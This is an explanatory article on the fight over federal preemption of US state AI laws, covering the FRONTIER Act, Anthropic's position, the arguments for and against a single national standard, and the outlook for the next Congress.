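The Trump administration has spent much of the past two years trying to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, a vote Amodei later cited in explaining why Anthropic had supported California's SB 53. That December, congressional negotiators left federal preemption (overriding state law) out of the annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

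An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump also urged Congress to override state rules, as Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state law.

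The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced the next month, would override less state law. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still pass laws to protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone. Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas. Calvin thinks it would also stop states from suspending a dangerous model. Cimino promised to revise the wording to make clear that states keep an important role.

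Supporters of a single national standard say that developers cannot sensibly follow dozens of different rules. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises their view that national consistency would help innovation. Another argument for a single standard concerns freedom. A model's developer usually serves the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. Suppose, for example, that each of 50 state regulators could block a model and had a 2% chance of doing so without good reason in a given year. If they acted independently, the chance that at least one would block a model without good reason that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

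Opponents of preemption fear that Congress will remove the state rules and put little in their place. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted by ArcaMax, said the June draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a "federal ceiling". He also argued that states had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. States have so far been fairly cautious about frontier AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the strictest state bills had made little progress, while more modest ones that resemble the industry's own practices had become law.

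A single regulator also gives one political party control over the rules for everybody. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft bill that would require independent audits of AI for bias against viewpoints and political affiliations, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* (2026). Developers might sue or withdraw from a single state that required such audits, but a federal requirement would be much harder to escape.

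Fifty state regulators therefore threaten freedom more if each can block a model alone than if they can only demand information or sue over proven harm. Duplicate reports waste a company's time, but they also give the public another source if federal officials are hiding something. This suggests giving one federal body the power to block models, under close judicial supervision, and leaving states free to require disclosure. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would take away much of that freedom.

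It does let state attorneys general receive audit reports and sue the largest developers for violating the verification rules. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case must pause until the federal one ends. An administration could protect a favored company by suing it and pursuing the case slowly.

Trahan has been rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Federal law would then set a minimum, but companies would not get the single standard that Obernolte wanted, and he has not agreed to the changes. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on another safety bill in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said it was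 the only viable option before 2027.

Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They are generally more willing to let states regulate AI, but they will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto.
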